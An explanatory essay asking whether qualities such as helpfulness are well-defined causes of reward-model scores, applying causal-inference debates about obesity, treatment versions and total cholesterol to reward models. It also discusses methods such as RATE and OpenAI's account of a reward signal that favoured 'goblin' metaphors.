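# Are Abstract Response Qualities Well-Defined Causes of Reward?

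## Response qualities, reward models and what counts as a cause

A reward model is a trained function that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a number rating how good the response is. Developers use these numbers to shape the behaviour of chat systems, so people want to know what determines them. People usually answer by naming a quality the model rewards, meaning a high-level property of the response such as helpfulness, length or a cheerful tone. Papers often call these qualities "attributes" or "concepts".

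People who say "this reward model rewards helpfulness" almost always mean that a response's score would change if its helpfulness changed, which is a causal claim. This is stronger than saying that helpful responses tend to get high scores. If the helpful responses in some collection also had the cleanest spelling, and the model reacted only to spelling, they would score higher even though the model didn't reward helpfulness. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) explicitly adopts the causal reading and sets out to measure the effect of a quality on the score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test explanations. An explanation passes only if adding the named behaviour to the lower-scoring of two responses raises its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one lowers that score. When the language model GPT-4o proposed explanations for one reward model,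 about 36 per cent passed. The best explainer trained for the task reached 48 per cent. Clumsy rewriting probably accounts for some of the failures, but even plausible explanations of a score clearly need to be checked.

A response can become more helpful in many ways, and these may change the score by different amounts or in different directions. It is then unclear what "if the helpfulness changed" refers to, even before we try to check what would happen.

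### How a reward model gets its numbers

Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, take off the part that predicts the next word, and attach a layer that outputs a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. The training data consist of pairs. For each prompt somebody compares two responses and marks one "chosen" and the other "rejected"; as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, explain, the judge may be a person, another language model or an automatic check against a known answer. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

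loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula is based on the 1952 Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50 per cent, and if the gap is 2, the higher-scoring response has about an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. This doesn't affect causal claims, because an effect is a difference between scores.

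The loss has no term for helpfulness or any other quality. The labels record only which response was preferred, not why, so training can make the reward model sensitive to helpfulness or, just as easily, to anything that tended to accompany helpfulness in the pairs. We can't tell which happened from the training objective alone.

The scores matter because developers use them to train language models, choose between responses, filter training data and evaluate finished models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model until its responses score higher. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the top score. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how an unnoticed sensitivity in the scoring affected ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. Staff eventually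 traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, this signal scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without either word. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly rewarded metaphors with creatures in them, and removed the signal.

### Potential outcomes and versions

Statisticians express causal claims through interventions and potential outcomes. An intervention, real or hypothetical, sets a variable to a chosen value. A potential outcome is the outcome a unit would have if an intervention set the treatment to a given value. In medicine, the unit is typically a patient and the treatment a drug. With a reward model, the unit is a prompt with its response, the treatment is a quality of the response, and the outcome is the score.

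Imagine that a user asks how long to boil an egg and gets the response "Nine minutes", which a labeller marks as unhelpful. The unit has one potential outcome with helpfulness switched on and another with it switched off, and the difference between them is the effect of helpfulness on this unit. The average treatment effect is the mean of such differences when helpfulness goes on for everyone and off for everyone. If switching it on adds 2 to the score for the egg question and nothing for a question about tax, the average over the two is 1. Reber and colleagues write it like this:

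ATE = E[ R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) ]

X is the prompt, R is the reward model, and E is the average over prompts and responses. Y(1) and Y(0) are the response as it would be with and without the quality.

R is a fixed function whose output is determined by the text it is given, so any vagueness in the formula must come from Y(1) and Y(0), each of which has to be one particular text. In the egg example, Y(1) could be "Nine minutes for a firm yolk, six for a soft one". It could also keep the nine minutes and add a line about cooling the egg in cold water, or it could be a question about which yolk the user wants. Each of these is a version, one specific way in which a response can have, gain or lose a quality. The three versions might change the score by +1.0, +0.4 and −0.3, and "the response with helpfulness switched on" does not specify which version is meant.

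Multiple versions of a treatment threaten consistency, the condition that the outcome observed under a treatment value equals the potential outcome for that value. Suppose a user received the answer with both cooking times, and it scored 1.5. By consistency, this unit scores 1.5 whenever an intervention makes its response helpful. But an editor who had made the response helpful by adding the line about cold water would have got a different score. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide to causal inference for anthropologists, units can receive different versions as long as the variation makes no meaningful difference to the effect. The issue hardly arises for some treatments, such as a pill with a fixed dose, which comes in one form. Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026) mention this example in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted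 outcomes*, but their own case is radiotherapy, where each patient has a separate plan of doses to the organs around the tumour.

Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2019), in *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on breastfeeding and infants' weight at three months. "Starting breastfeeding" covers mothers who soon stop and mothers who carry on. In the simulation, starting added 387 grams on average if there was no programme to encourage breastfeeding, 422 grams if every mother was offered one, and 450 grams if every mother followed it. The programme lengthened breastfeeding among those who started, so the mix of versions of "starting breastfeeding" changed, and the effect changed with it. Goetghebeur and colleagues accept an effect averaged over a mix of versions, provided that nobody applies it to a setting with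 a different mix.

This suggests that an intervention is well-defined if it is specified precisely enough to fix a single outcome, or a single distribution of outcomes, for each unit. "Replace the response with this exact sentence about firm and soft yolks" meets this standard. So does "let this language model rewrite the response under this instruction", as long as the model, its settings and the instruction stay the same, because the procedure then fixes a distribution of texts and therefore of scores. "Make it helpful" alone fixes neither an outcome nor a distribution. Statisticians disagree about how much that matters, and their dispute developed around cases such as obesity.

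### Only the wording can change

A response's wording and its prompt together determine all its qualities. The prompt matters because, as Reber and colleagues point out, a recipe can be a helpful answer to a question about cooking and a useless one to a question about history. A quality does not determine the wording, however, since many wordings share the same quality.

Political scientists encountered this structure when they began to use texts as treatments in experiments. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) call the rule that sorts texts into categories a "codebook function". One of their examples sorts candidate biographies by whether they mention military service, which puts very different biographies in the same category. The experimenter can randomly assign biographies to voters, but can only assign "military service" as part of a particular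 biography. To speak of the category's effect, Egami and colleagues add the assumption that two texts in the same category draw the same reaction on average, which they call sufficiency. In their example of how this can fail, a biography adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. It still mentions military service, but voters would presumably react quite differently.

A reward model's score sometimes varies very little among texts that share a quality. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for one-token answers (a token is a word or fragment of a word) to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model with two billion parameters gave 4.56 to "LOVE" and 4.28 to "Love". Any sensible codebook would treat these as the same answer, and the gap of 0.28 is tiny compared with the distance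 to the lowest scores, which are below −9.

One part of Malik and colleagues' benchmark shows that the variation can also be a practical worry. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and the benchmark tests whether the gap in score between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. In causal terms, it tests whether being correct affects the score more than which correct answer the response gives. Leading models got between 67 and 91 out of 100 on this part, though the mark also counts plain accuracy.

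Like an editor, an experimenter can make a response more helpful only by changing its words. The same is true of length, even though a computer can measure it exactly, because anyone who adds twenty words to a response must choose which words to add.

Asking the editor to "keep everything else the same" doesn't help much either, because the phrase can mean more than one thing. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, split a text into the property of interest and the rest. Their "isolated" effect compares texts with and without the property while the rest follows the same distribution in both groups. A "natural" effect lets the rest vary as it usually does with the property. *Text-Transport* (2023) uses natural effects, arguing that optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion and that the effect of optimism without it would be hard to interpret.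 A report on "the effect of optimism" could therefore mean either effect. Lin and colleagues also consider consistency their hardest assumption to satisfy for text, since any workable summary of "the rest" may leave out something important.

### Definition, identification and size

Discussions of what reward models reward often fail to separate the questions of whether an effect is well defined, whether the data identify it, and how large it is. Data identify an effect if, together with stated assumptions, they determine it.

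In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) separate whether an effect is well defined from whether data can identify it. They study whether polite complaints get faster replies. They imagine telling people to write politely, and call this intervention well defined because somebody could in theory carry it out. This may not be enough, because people told to be polite will do it in different ways, so the instruction fixes a distribution of texts only once we know who is writing. Even if the intervention is well defined, existing complaints do not identify its effect without further assumptions, because polite complaints may also differ in topic or brevity, which affect reply time too. There were also so many complaints that the researchers needed software to label which were polite, and in their tests the estimates could be inaccurate when fewer than 80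 per cent of the labels were right.

The same analysis applies to the goblins. OpenAI compared outputs that happened to contain creature words with outputs that did not. This leaves a gap in identification, because the outputs with creature words may have been more playful throughout, and the signal was meant to encourage playfulness. This comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the word from that of the style around it. Creature words went with higher scores in 76.2 per cent of the datasets, but this figure does not measure how much higher the scores were. "Adding a goblin" is also loosely defined, since a goblin can enter a response as a metaphor for a software bug, as a joke at the end or as the topic itself.

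Better data can often repair identification. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that complete responses are rarely also succinct, which leaves few examples for separating the two qualities. Statisticians call this a failure of overlap, the condition that responses with and without a quality both occur at every setting of the features held fixed. Researchers can address it by commissioning responses that are both complete and succinct. More responses will not help, however, when nobody has specified which change "more helpful" refers to. Reber and colleagues focus mostly on identification, using a language model to rewrite responses, but they also acknowledge this second problem: "Ambiguity in interventions is unavoidable in causal inference." They propose wording the rewriting instruction more precisely. They add that a new instruction changes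 the quality under study, which amounts to conceding that the word "helpfulness" alone had not specified that quality.

Reward models are unusually well suited to studying how a cause is defined, because they can score each version of a response that we want to compare. A patient either takes the drug or does not, so the other outcome is never known. Goetghebeur and colleagues could compare outcomes for the same mother under several treatments only because they had simulated her. Anyone with access to a reward model can score all three egg answers, then score the original again. Christian and colleagues ran every token in each model's vocabulary through ten reward models, about 256,000 tokens for those built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. Nobody can score every possible longer response, since two tokens from the Gemma vocabulary already make some 65 billion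 combinations, but a computer can score any version that a person can write down.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that often no more than one person judges a given pair of responses in the training data. Claims about what human raters reward, unlike claims about reward models, therefore have the same problem of missing outcomes as claims about the effects of drugs.

For the trained function itself, missing outcomes cannot explain why an effect is unclear. If the three egg answers change the score by +1.0, +0.4 and −0.3, measuring them further will not give a single effect of helpfulness on that response. To define one, a person has to specify which answer they mean, or what mix of answers.

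## Obesity and mortality, the dispute over ill-defined treatments

Epidemiologists ran into the same problem with body weight. Many had followed obese and leaner people, compared their death rates and reported the difference as an effect of obesity on mortality. In 2008 two researchers at Harvard objected that nobody had made clear which effect this was. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers joined the dispute, which is still going on. In 2025, *Inconsistent consistency*, by Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues, evaluated the demand for well-defined interventions in applied research.

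The objection goes back to a slogan that the statistician Paul Holland published in 1986, "no causation without manipulation". Taken literally, it says that something can be a cause only if somebody could change it, which would rule out earthquakes and heat waves. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and the biostatistician James Robins, gives it a milder reading. Under this reading, causal claims need sufficiently well-defined interventions, but nobody has to be able to carry them out. For example, scientists considered the effects of genetic variants well defined before anyone could edit a gene. Much of the later dispute comes from critics attacking the literal reading while the slogan's defenders hold the milder one.

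### One body mass index, several ways to reach it

Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and a person with an index of 30 or more traditionally counts as obese. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that observational studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency. Researchers who run these studies don't specify how people's index would be changed, and different methods may lead to different mortality even if the same person ends up with the same index. People lose weight by exercising, eating less, having liposuction or taking up smoking. Exercise probably helps the heart whatever it does to weight, and smoking harms the lungs. So if a man with an index of 20 lives to 80, we can't conclude that he would also have lived to 80 if somebody had brought his index to 20, because we don't know what method they would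 have used, and usually we don't know how he reached his own index either.

Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, reject this argument but illustrate it well with invented figures. Instead of attributing 100,000 deaths a year to obesity, one would have to say that exercise could prevent 100,000 deaths among obese people, diet 50,000, the two combined 120,000, and liposuction none.

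Hernán and Robins give the example of a man called Zeus. On his 35th birthday, we decide to make him gain 20 kilograms by the age of 40. In one universe we cut his exercise, and he dies of a heart attack at 49. In another, identical until that birthday, we feed him more, and he has no fatal heart attack before 50. "Weight gain of 20 kg" describes both universes, so it doesn't determine whether Zeus has a fatal heart attack before 50. Giving someone a weight-loss pill avoids this problem because it doesn't require a further decision about diet or exercise.

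*Causal Inference* points out that spelling out the method and the dates, an obvious remedy, would give the effect of a particular programme rather than the effect of obesity. Reber and colleagues acknowledged the same problem with response qualities, conceding that rewording the rewriting instruction changes the quality under study. Hernán concludes on his web page that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" isn't a good scientific question. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes a rule that several statisticians and philosophers have adopted: a variable is suitable for studying effects on some outcome only if there are well-defined interventions on it with respect to that outcome. Helpfulness could fail this test before anyone collects scores.

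Hernán and Robins see the appeal of replying that it is still worth knowing that many deaths wouldn't happen if obese people somehow lost weight, even if nobody can say how. They give two reasons for resisting this reply. First, an intervention nobody has described may be absurd. Comparing obese and non-obese people at age 40 amounts to imagining an experiment in which the obese people drop to a body mass index of 25 overnight, which almost nobody does in real life. Second, a fair comparison becomes harder. People who diet differ from people who take up running, so what we need to adjust for depends on which change we have in mind.

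They accept that a researcher with no data on methods of weight loss can still study a loss of 5 per cent of body mass index a year, starting at age 40 and continuing as long as the index is above 25. This leaves the method open but describes something people could do. If that isn't possible either, the researcher can still use obesity to predict death. Obesity may predict death because it is a cause, as smoking is of lung cancer, or only because it is associated with a cause, as carrying a lighter is associated with smoking.

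### How much detail is enough

Hernán's best-known advice on ill-defined treatments comes from a 2016 article, *Does water kill?* Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, a set of slides for a sociology reading group, describes its main example. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow worked out that water was killing people. But "Does drinking water kill?" is too vague to answer, so Hernán makes the question more precise in steps. He specifies fresh water, then a swig of fresh water, then a swig from the Broad Street pump, then a swig from that pump between August 31 and September 10. Finally, he adds that the comparison is with somebody who gets all their water from other pumps, and that the drinker doesn't start a rehydration treatment if diarrhoea begins. Hernán recommends continuing like this "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

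The comparison also matters for response qualities. A response can be unhelpful because it is wrong, evasive or nearly empty, and the effect on reward of making it helpful depends on which of these it was.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which vagueness is "meaningful". A study of running doesn't need to specify whether people go clockwise or anticlockwise round the park, because scientists agree that the direction doesn't affect health. But the textbook acknowledges that they don't know whether any meaningful vagueness remains. Experts judge this from what they currently know, and they may be wrong. If somebody discovered that leaning to the right while running is harmful, the protocol would have to specify the direction.

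Even careful experimenters leave parts of a treatment unspecified. Hernán and Robins imagine two randomised trials of an operation, with identical patients and identical protocols that don't say which surgeon should treat which patient. In one trial, the high-risk patients go to the experienced surgeons and hardly anybody dies. In the other, the organisers ignore risk and experience when they assign surgeons, and many high-risk patients die after operations by beginners. Randomisation worked in both trials, so confounding can't explain the difference in deaths. It arose because the two teams gave different versions of the same treatment.

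### Whether the demand is too narrow for science

Vandenbroucke and colleagues, two epidemiologists and a philosopher, think that advice like Hernán's would damage epidemiology. Some of their objections concern whether a cause must be feasible to change. Doctors considered high cholesterol a cause of heart disease long before statins gave them an effective way to lower it. Nobody can yet remove a harmful BRCA1 mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, but it would be strange to say that the mutation will become a cause only once somebody invents a way to remove it.

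Vandenbroucke and colleagues' deeper objection is about specificity, and it applies whether or not anyone can carry out the intervention. Hernán and Taubman had offered an hour of strenuous exercise a day as a better-defined alternative to obesity. But an hour of boxing and an hour of cycling may affect mortality quite differently, so by the same standard "exercise" is ill-defined as well. Vandenbroucke and colleagues call this a double standard. If we specify "running" instead, we need to know whether sprinting differs from middle-distance running, and then whether sprinting 100 metres differs from sprinting 200. We would have to answer an endless series of causal questions before we could ask any. They add that the means sometimes hardly matter. Several kinds of drug lower blood pressure by quite different mechanisms, and patients generally benefit whichever one they take.

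They argue instead for "pragmatic pluralism", in which researchers use whichever concept of cause suits the problem. Asking which intervention somebody has in mind can be useful for designing a policy but unhelpful for finding out what makes people ill.

Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, reply that hardly anyone holds the position that the feasibility objections criticize. Researchers in their tradition have estimated what the death rate in intensive care would be if no patient caught an infection in hospital, though no existing measure could prevent every such infection. Daniel and colleagues see no problem with BRCA1 either, because we can imagine that a child hadn't inherited the mutation while all its other genes and its surroundings at that moment stayed the same. Imagining an obese person as not obese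 is much harder, because we have to specify where the weight came off. Evidence from heart research suggests that it matters whether this was the waist or the hips.

Daniel and colleagues also separate two kinds of statement. "Exposure E is a cause of disease D" requires little precision, but "E raises the risk of D by 20 per cent" requires a lot, since a reader can't interpret the number without knowing what change in E it refers to. They suspect that philosophers mostly care about the first kind and epidemiologists about the second. This probably explains why the two groups misunderstand each other, but it doesn't answer the point about exercise. The answer there is only practical. Researchers have to compromise, because a more precise question is clearer but also more likely to describe something that nobody in the data did exactly.

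In their *Authors' Reply* to other critics, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) welcomed the point that interventions needn't be feasible, but complained that nobody had yet defined "well-defined intervention". They thought an hour of exercise a day was no better specified than having a body mass index of 25 rather than 35. They also asked why, if an intervention is just an imagined adjustment of some variable, that variable couldn't be obesity itself.

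### VanderWeele's definition

Two years later, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele offered a definition in the appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework* (2018). He defines a hypothetical intervention as the specification of a state, X = x, which may be contrary to fact. It is well defined, for a given outcome and population, if X = x, the state of everything else in the world, and the laws of nature together allow each individual only one value of the outcome, or only one probability distribution over its values. The intervention is ambiguous if X = x is consistent with several states of the universe that entail different outcomes. The definition does not require that a human being could bring X = x about.

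VanderWeele contrasts a genetic variant with the temperature in a town. We can easily picture one variant being different with everything else the same. If the town had been at 40 degrees rather than 30, though, the wind, the air pressure and the temperature in neighbouring towns would probably have been different too. Several combinations of these changes are possible, and they might have very different consequences. Human actions tend to be easier to picture in isolation, which may be why people are comfortable with them as causes. But actions can also be ambiguous. For example, "He takes pill A" doesn't specify whether he takes it in the morning or the evening, which could matter for some patients.

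Applied strictly, the definition excludes any state under which even one individual has two possible outcomes. VanderWeele nevertheless treats ambiguity as a matter of degree, because almost any description leaves some details open, and what matters is how much those details affect the outcome. The degree of ambiguity therefore depends on which outcome is studied. Two ways of changing somebody's diet might lead to blood pressures of 124 and 127, which makes the change ambiguous for exact blood pressure but not for whether the pressure is above 130. Investigators can reduce ambiguity by describing the state in more detail or choosing a coarser outcome, and then decide how much of the remaining ambiguity to accept.

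Obesity can be too vague a treatment when the outcome is a heart attack but clear enough when the outcome is a job interview. *Causal Inference* gives the example of asking whether obesity makes employers less likely to interview applicants after seeing a résumé and a photograph. The employer reacts to how the applicant looks, so it may make no difference whether diet or inactivity caused the obesity.

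### Pearl's reply

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, thinks the whole worry rests on a confusion. He developed structural causal models, in which each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of the variables it directly responds to. In Pearl's *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018), the disputed quantity is

P(death | do(obesity = x))

which is the probability of death if we set obesity to x. To calculate it, we delete the equation that normally determines obesity, put the value x in its place and leave all the other equations alone. Diet and exercise keep whatever values they had. Everything that responds to obesity now responds to x.

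Consistency is then a theorem rather than an assumption that could fail. If somebody's obesity already equals x, replacing its equation with the value x changes nothing, so the outcome must be the one we observed. Pearl says consistency only appears to fail when people confuse the condition "had he been lean" with the method they would use to make him lean. Anybody choosing between methods needs to know their side effects, but those are effects of the method. do(obesity = x) doesn't specify how obesity comes to equal x, and somebody who wants the effect of dieting can write do(diet = z) instead.

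Pearl's best examples come from outside the obesity debate. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, each of which has its own effects. We still say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is, without mentioning how the air got in. Doctors similarly talk about the effects of blood pressure. Pearl argues that if an effect were ill-defined whenever it depended on how the cause was changed, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, and there would be no clear reason to measure it.

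He also explains why researchers would want to know an effect that no available policy could produce. Governments can restrict cigarette advertising but can't simply stop people smoking. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking because it depends on biology and so carries over from one country to another, whereas the effect of advertising depends on how suggestible people are. If smoking had no effect on cancer, we would know that a cigarette tax wouldn't reduce cancer. This inference holds only if the tax can't affect cancer in some other way, such as through the money people save. Knowing the effect of smoking is therefore useful, but it can't replace knowing the effect of the particular policy.

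Pearl concedes more than his tone suggests. He accepts that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, and that a proper description would list many factors, some of them hard to measure. He also accepts that "paint the wall red or blue" and "exercise at least half an hour a day" are only partly specified. Such either-or conditions yield a range of values unless further assumptions narrow it to one. In his imagined experiment on obesity, "Lady Nature" raises the fat content of a certain muscle by 1 per cent. This change is far more definite than "becoming obese", and Hernán would presumably accept it.

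Pearl's neutrality resolves vagueness about how a state came about, but not vagueness about what the state is. Two people can both have an index of 32, one with the fat around the waist and the other with it on the hips, so do(index = 32) doesn't specify which body is meant, however the index came to be 32. Lundberg's slides summarize Pearl's position as follows: if something remains vague, the causal diagram wasn't precise enough and was therefore wrong. In practice this comes close to Hernán's demand for more detail. The two sides still differ over cases like the town's temperature, where VanderWeele worries about what else would have to change, whereas Pearl would hold the wind and the neighbouring towns fixed and change only the temperature.

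### When the neutral effect matches a practical one

Etievant and Viallon (2019), in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?*, work out how Pearl's neutral effect relates to things people could do. Their example is the effect of obesity at age 20 on cancer by age 50. They note that earlier writers mostly considered treatments that come before their versions, as when a doctor orders an operation and a surgeon then picks a technique. With obesity, the versions come first. For example, someone may exercise 45 or 72 minutes a day and be lean at 20 as a result.

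They divide the causes of obesity into those that affect cancer only through obesity, which they call U, and those that also affect it in other ways, which they call W. If we keep people lean by changing U, we get exactly the neutral effect:

P(cancer | do(U = u)) = P(cancer | do(obesity = 0))

It doesn't matter which value of U we choose, as long as it keeps the person lean. If we keep people lean by changing W, we get something else:

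P(cancer | do(W = w)) = P(cancer | do(obesity = 0, W = w))

Suppose obesity raises the risk of cancer by 4 percentage points, and regular exercise both keeps people lean and directly lowers the risk by 3 points. For people who would otherwise be inactive and obese, an exercise programme lowers the risk by 7 points. A change that worked through weight alone would lower it by 4 points. This is the neutral effect of obesity, which in a simple additive model like this one is the part of the programme's effect that passes through weight.

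Etievant and Viallon think that most modifiable causes of obesity, including diet and exercise, belong to W for many cancers. This supports Hernán and Taubman's warning that we can't learn what a diet or exercise programme would do from an estimated effect of obesity. It also means that we couldn't learn the effect of obesity from a clinical trial of exercise, so running an experiment doesn't settle which effect we should estimate.

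### What "helpfulness raises reward" would need

VanderWeele's definition fits a reward model well. The function R, which turns a prompt and a response into a score, takes the place of the laws of nature, and the prompt takes the place of the rest of the universe. R is a file of parameters that anyone with access can run, whereas philosophers disagree about what a law of nature is. The model also resembles the employer looking at photographs, because how a response was written affects its score only through the text. The versions that matter are therefore the different texts.

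The three helpful answers to the egg question changed the score by +1.0, +0.4 and −0.3. "The response is helpful" is true of all three, but R entails a different score for each, so the intervention is ambiguous on VanderWeele's definition. It remains ambiguous even if we ask only whether the score rises, because the third answer, which asks the user what kind of yolk they want, lowers it. If we exclude answers that only ask a question back, and the other two are the only ones left, then "making this response helpful raises its score" becomes well defined, though the size of the increase is still ambiguous. Over a thousand prompts, a single prompt with two conflicting versions violates the strict definition, so in practice people would have to report how often the versions conflict and how far apart they are.

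Responses satisfy Holland's slogan because anybody can edit them, though an edit directly changes only the wording. Hernán would want the edit and the comparison spelled out, perhaps as "add the time for a soft yolk, compared with leaving the bare answer 'Nine minutes'". That still leaves open which yolk comes first in the sentence. Experts had to agree that the direction of running is irrelevant, but here we can score both orders. If the scores differ by 0.05, the model's predicted preference between them is about 51 to 49, and most people would say the order doesn't need specifying. Somebody still has to choose how large a difference to ignore. The regress that troubled Vandenbroucke and colleagues ends here once we have specified one exact text, but a claim about that text reveals little about what a reward model rewards in general. A person who won't specify the change can still say that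 helpful responses tend to score higher, but as in the cigarette-lighter example, that is only a prediction until somebody shows that the relationship is causal.

Pearl's approach runs into a difficulty here that it doesn't have with tyres. Both helpfulness and the score depend on the prompt and the wording:

helpfulness = h(prompt, response)
score = R(prompt, response)

If we follow his procedure literally, we delete the first line, set helpfulness to 1 and leave the second line alone. The wording stays the same, so the score does too, and helpfulness has no effect on any reward model. Nobody who talks about rewarding helpfulness means this. Unlike pressure, which a tyre responds to, helpfulness is our description of the words that the reward model responds to.

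We could respond to this problem in three ways. We could look inside the network for an intermediate quantity that tracks helpfulness and affects the score, and change it directly. People could perform this Lady Nature experiment, but they would have to show that the quantity corresponds to helpfulness. We could also follow Pearl's concession about body mass index and replace the coarse label with a full list of factors, but for a response the full list is the text itself. Or we could read "had the response been helpful" as "had it been the first text, or the second, or the third". By Pearl's account, that gives a range, here from −0.3 to +1.0, unless we add assumptions about how to weigh the texts.

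The condition that Etievant and Viallon derive is the most demanding and the easiest to check. The wording would have to affect the score only through helpfulness for every way of making a response helpful to have the same effect, so equally helpful answers to the same prompt would get equal scores. This is a strict form of the sufficiency assumption that Egami and colleagues make for texts. If the egg answers are equally helpful, they violate it, because their scores differ by up to 1.3 points. The scores may instead reflect real differences in helpfulness, but showing this without circularity requires a finer measure of helpfulness that doesn't come from the reward model.

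The pluralists would let people say "helpfulness raises reward" without further specification, at least while those people are still working out why some responses score well. If nearly every way of being helpful raised the score by a similar amount, as with drugs for blood pressure, the pluralists would be right that specifying more is a waste of time. Daniel and colleagues would accept the bare statement that helpfulness is a cause of reward and ask for more detail once somebody attaches a number to it. With a reward model, however, the bare statement is too easily true. Almost any edit changes the score a little, so almost any quality is a cause of reward in the sense that some way of changing it changes the score. Saying that helpfulness "raises" reward is a stronger claim, because the score has to go up across the versions of helpfulness the speaker has in mind.

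## Total cholesterol, a cause with several versions

Total cholesterol is ambiguous because the same total can consist of different amounts of its parts. One part, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, contributes to plaque in the arteries. Another, high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, helps clear LDL from them. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) includes a third part, VLDL, which the usual example leaves out. Physicians can't simply drop the total, because they normally report it and use it to estimate the LDL level.

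Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested this by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered it. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced the disease. Diets that raise LDL and diets that raise HDL both raise total cholesterol, but they have opposite effects on the heart.

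Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, made up figures for a simplified case in which each part is either high or low:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Setting a patient's total to medium makes the probability of heart disease either 0.1 or 0.8. The probability in the imaginary population as a whole is about 0.48, so bringing everybody's total to medium could produce the best result in the table or the worst. Pearl's procedure of deleting the equation that normally determines a variable doesn't help here, because the total is by definition the sum of its parts, and an experimenter can't change that the way they could change a patient's diet.

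If someone asks for the effect of a medium total, Spirtes and Scheines suggest giving both probabilities, weighting them by how likely each combination seems, or replying "Can't tell". They consider it misleading to give one probability with no sign that others were possible, which is what a randomised trial does. If every patient in the trial took a drug that raised HDL and lowered LDL, the researchers would report 10 per cent, and they couldn't tell from their data that a different drug could lead to 80. The same problem arises when an experimenter has a language model make a thousand responses friendlier and then averages the changes in score, because the average depends on how that model makes them friendlier.

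### Why adjustment doesn't help

*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* calls total cholesterol a heterogeneous variable with respect to heart disease. This means that the same total can come about in several ways, which lead to significantly different probabilities of heart disease even under ideal interventions.

Comparing people with the same HDL doesn't solve this problem. Such a comparison would be the usual remedy if HDL were a confounder, something separate that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. But HDL is part of total cholesterol. Among people with the same HDL, those with a higher total have more LDL, so the comparison gives us the effect of LDL and leaves the effect of the total unclear. The paper concludes that researchers should then use the parts as causes, unless the heterogeneity is small enough to accept in exchange for a variable that is easier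 to measure or covers more cases.

Holding something fixed does help when the heterogeneity comes from the surroundings. Species may interact quite differently in two equally diverse habitats, so diversity may stabilize one habitat more than the other. Ecologists can compare habitats with similar interactions and still be studying diversity. For a reward model, the prompt is part of the surroundings, so it makes sense to compare responses to the same prompt. But a greeting is part of what makes a response friendly, so if we compare only responses with the same greeting, we are studying whatever friendliness is left.

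Confounding and heterogeneity are harder to tell apart in data than in theory. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) shows that a relation between aggregated variables can look confounded or unconfounded depending on how one intervenes. In the cholesterol example, no common cause links cholesterol to heart disease. Of the people with a medium total, about 73 per cent have high LDL and low HDL, and about 61 per cent of the whole group develop heart disease. A programme that brought others to a medium total with the same mix of LDL and HDL levels would also give 61 per cent, so the relation would look unconfounded. A programme that used only the HDL-raising drug would give 10 per cent, and most researchers would suspect confounding.

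### When the version makes no difference

The condition that total cholesterol fails is called treatment-variation irrelevance. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for the outcome a person would have if they received treatment a in version k. The condition is then

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for all versions k and k′ of a

and it has to hold for every person. It is separate from consistency, which can still hold at the level of versions. A patient who had surgery from surgeon 2 has the outcome that goes with surgery from surgeon 2, even if surgeon 3 would have done better. With a reward model this weaker kind of consistency is guaranteed, since the same prompt and text always get the same score.

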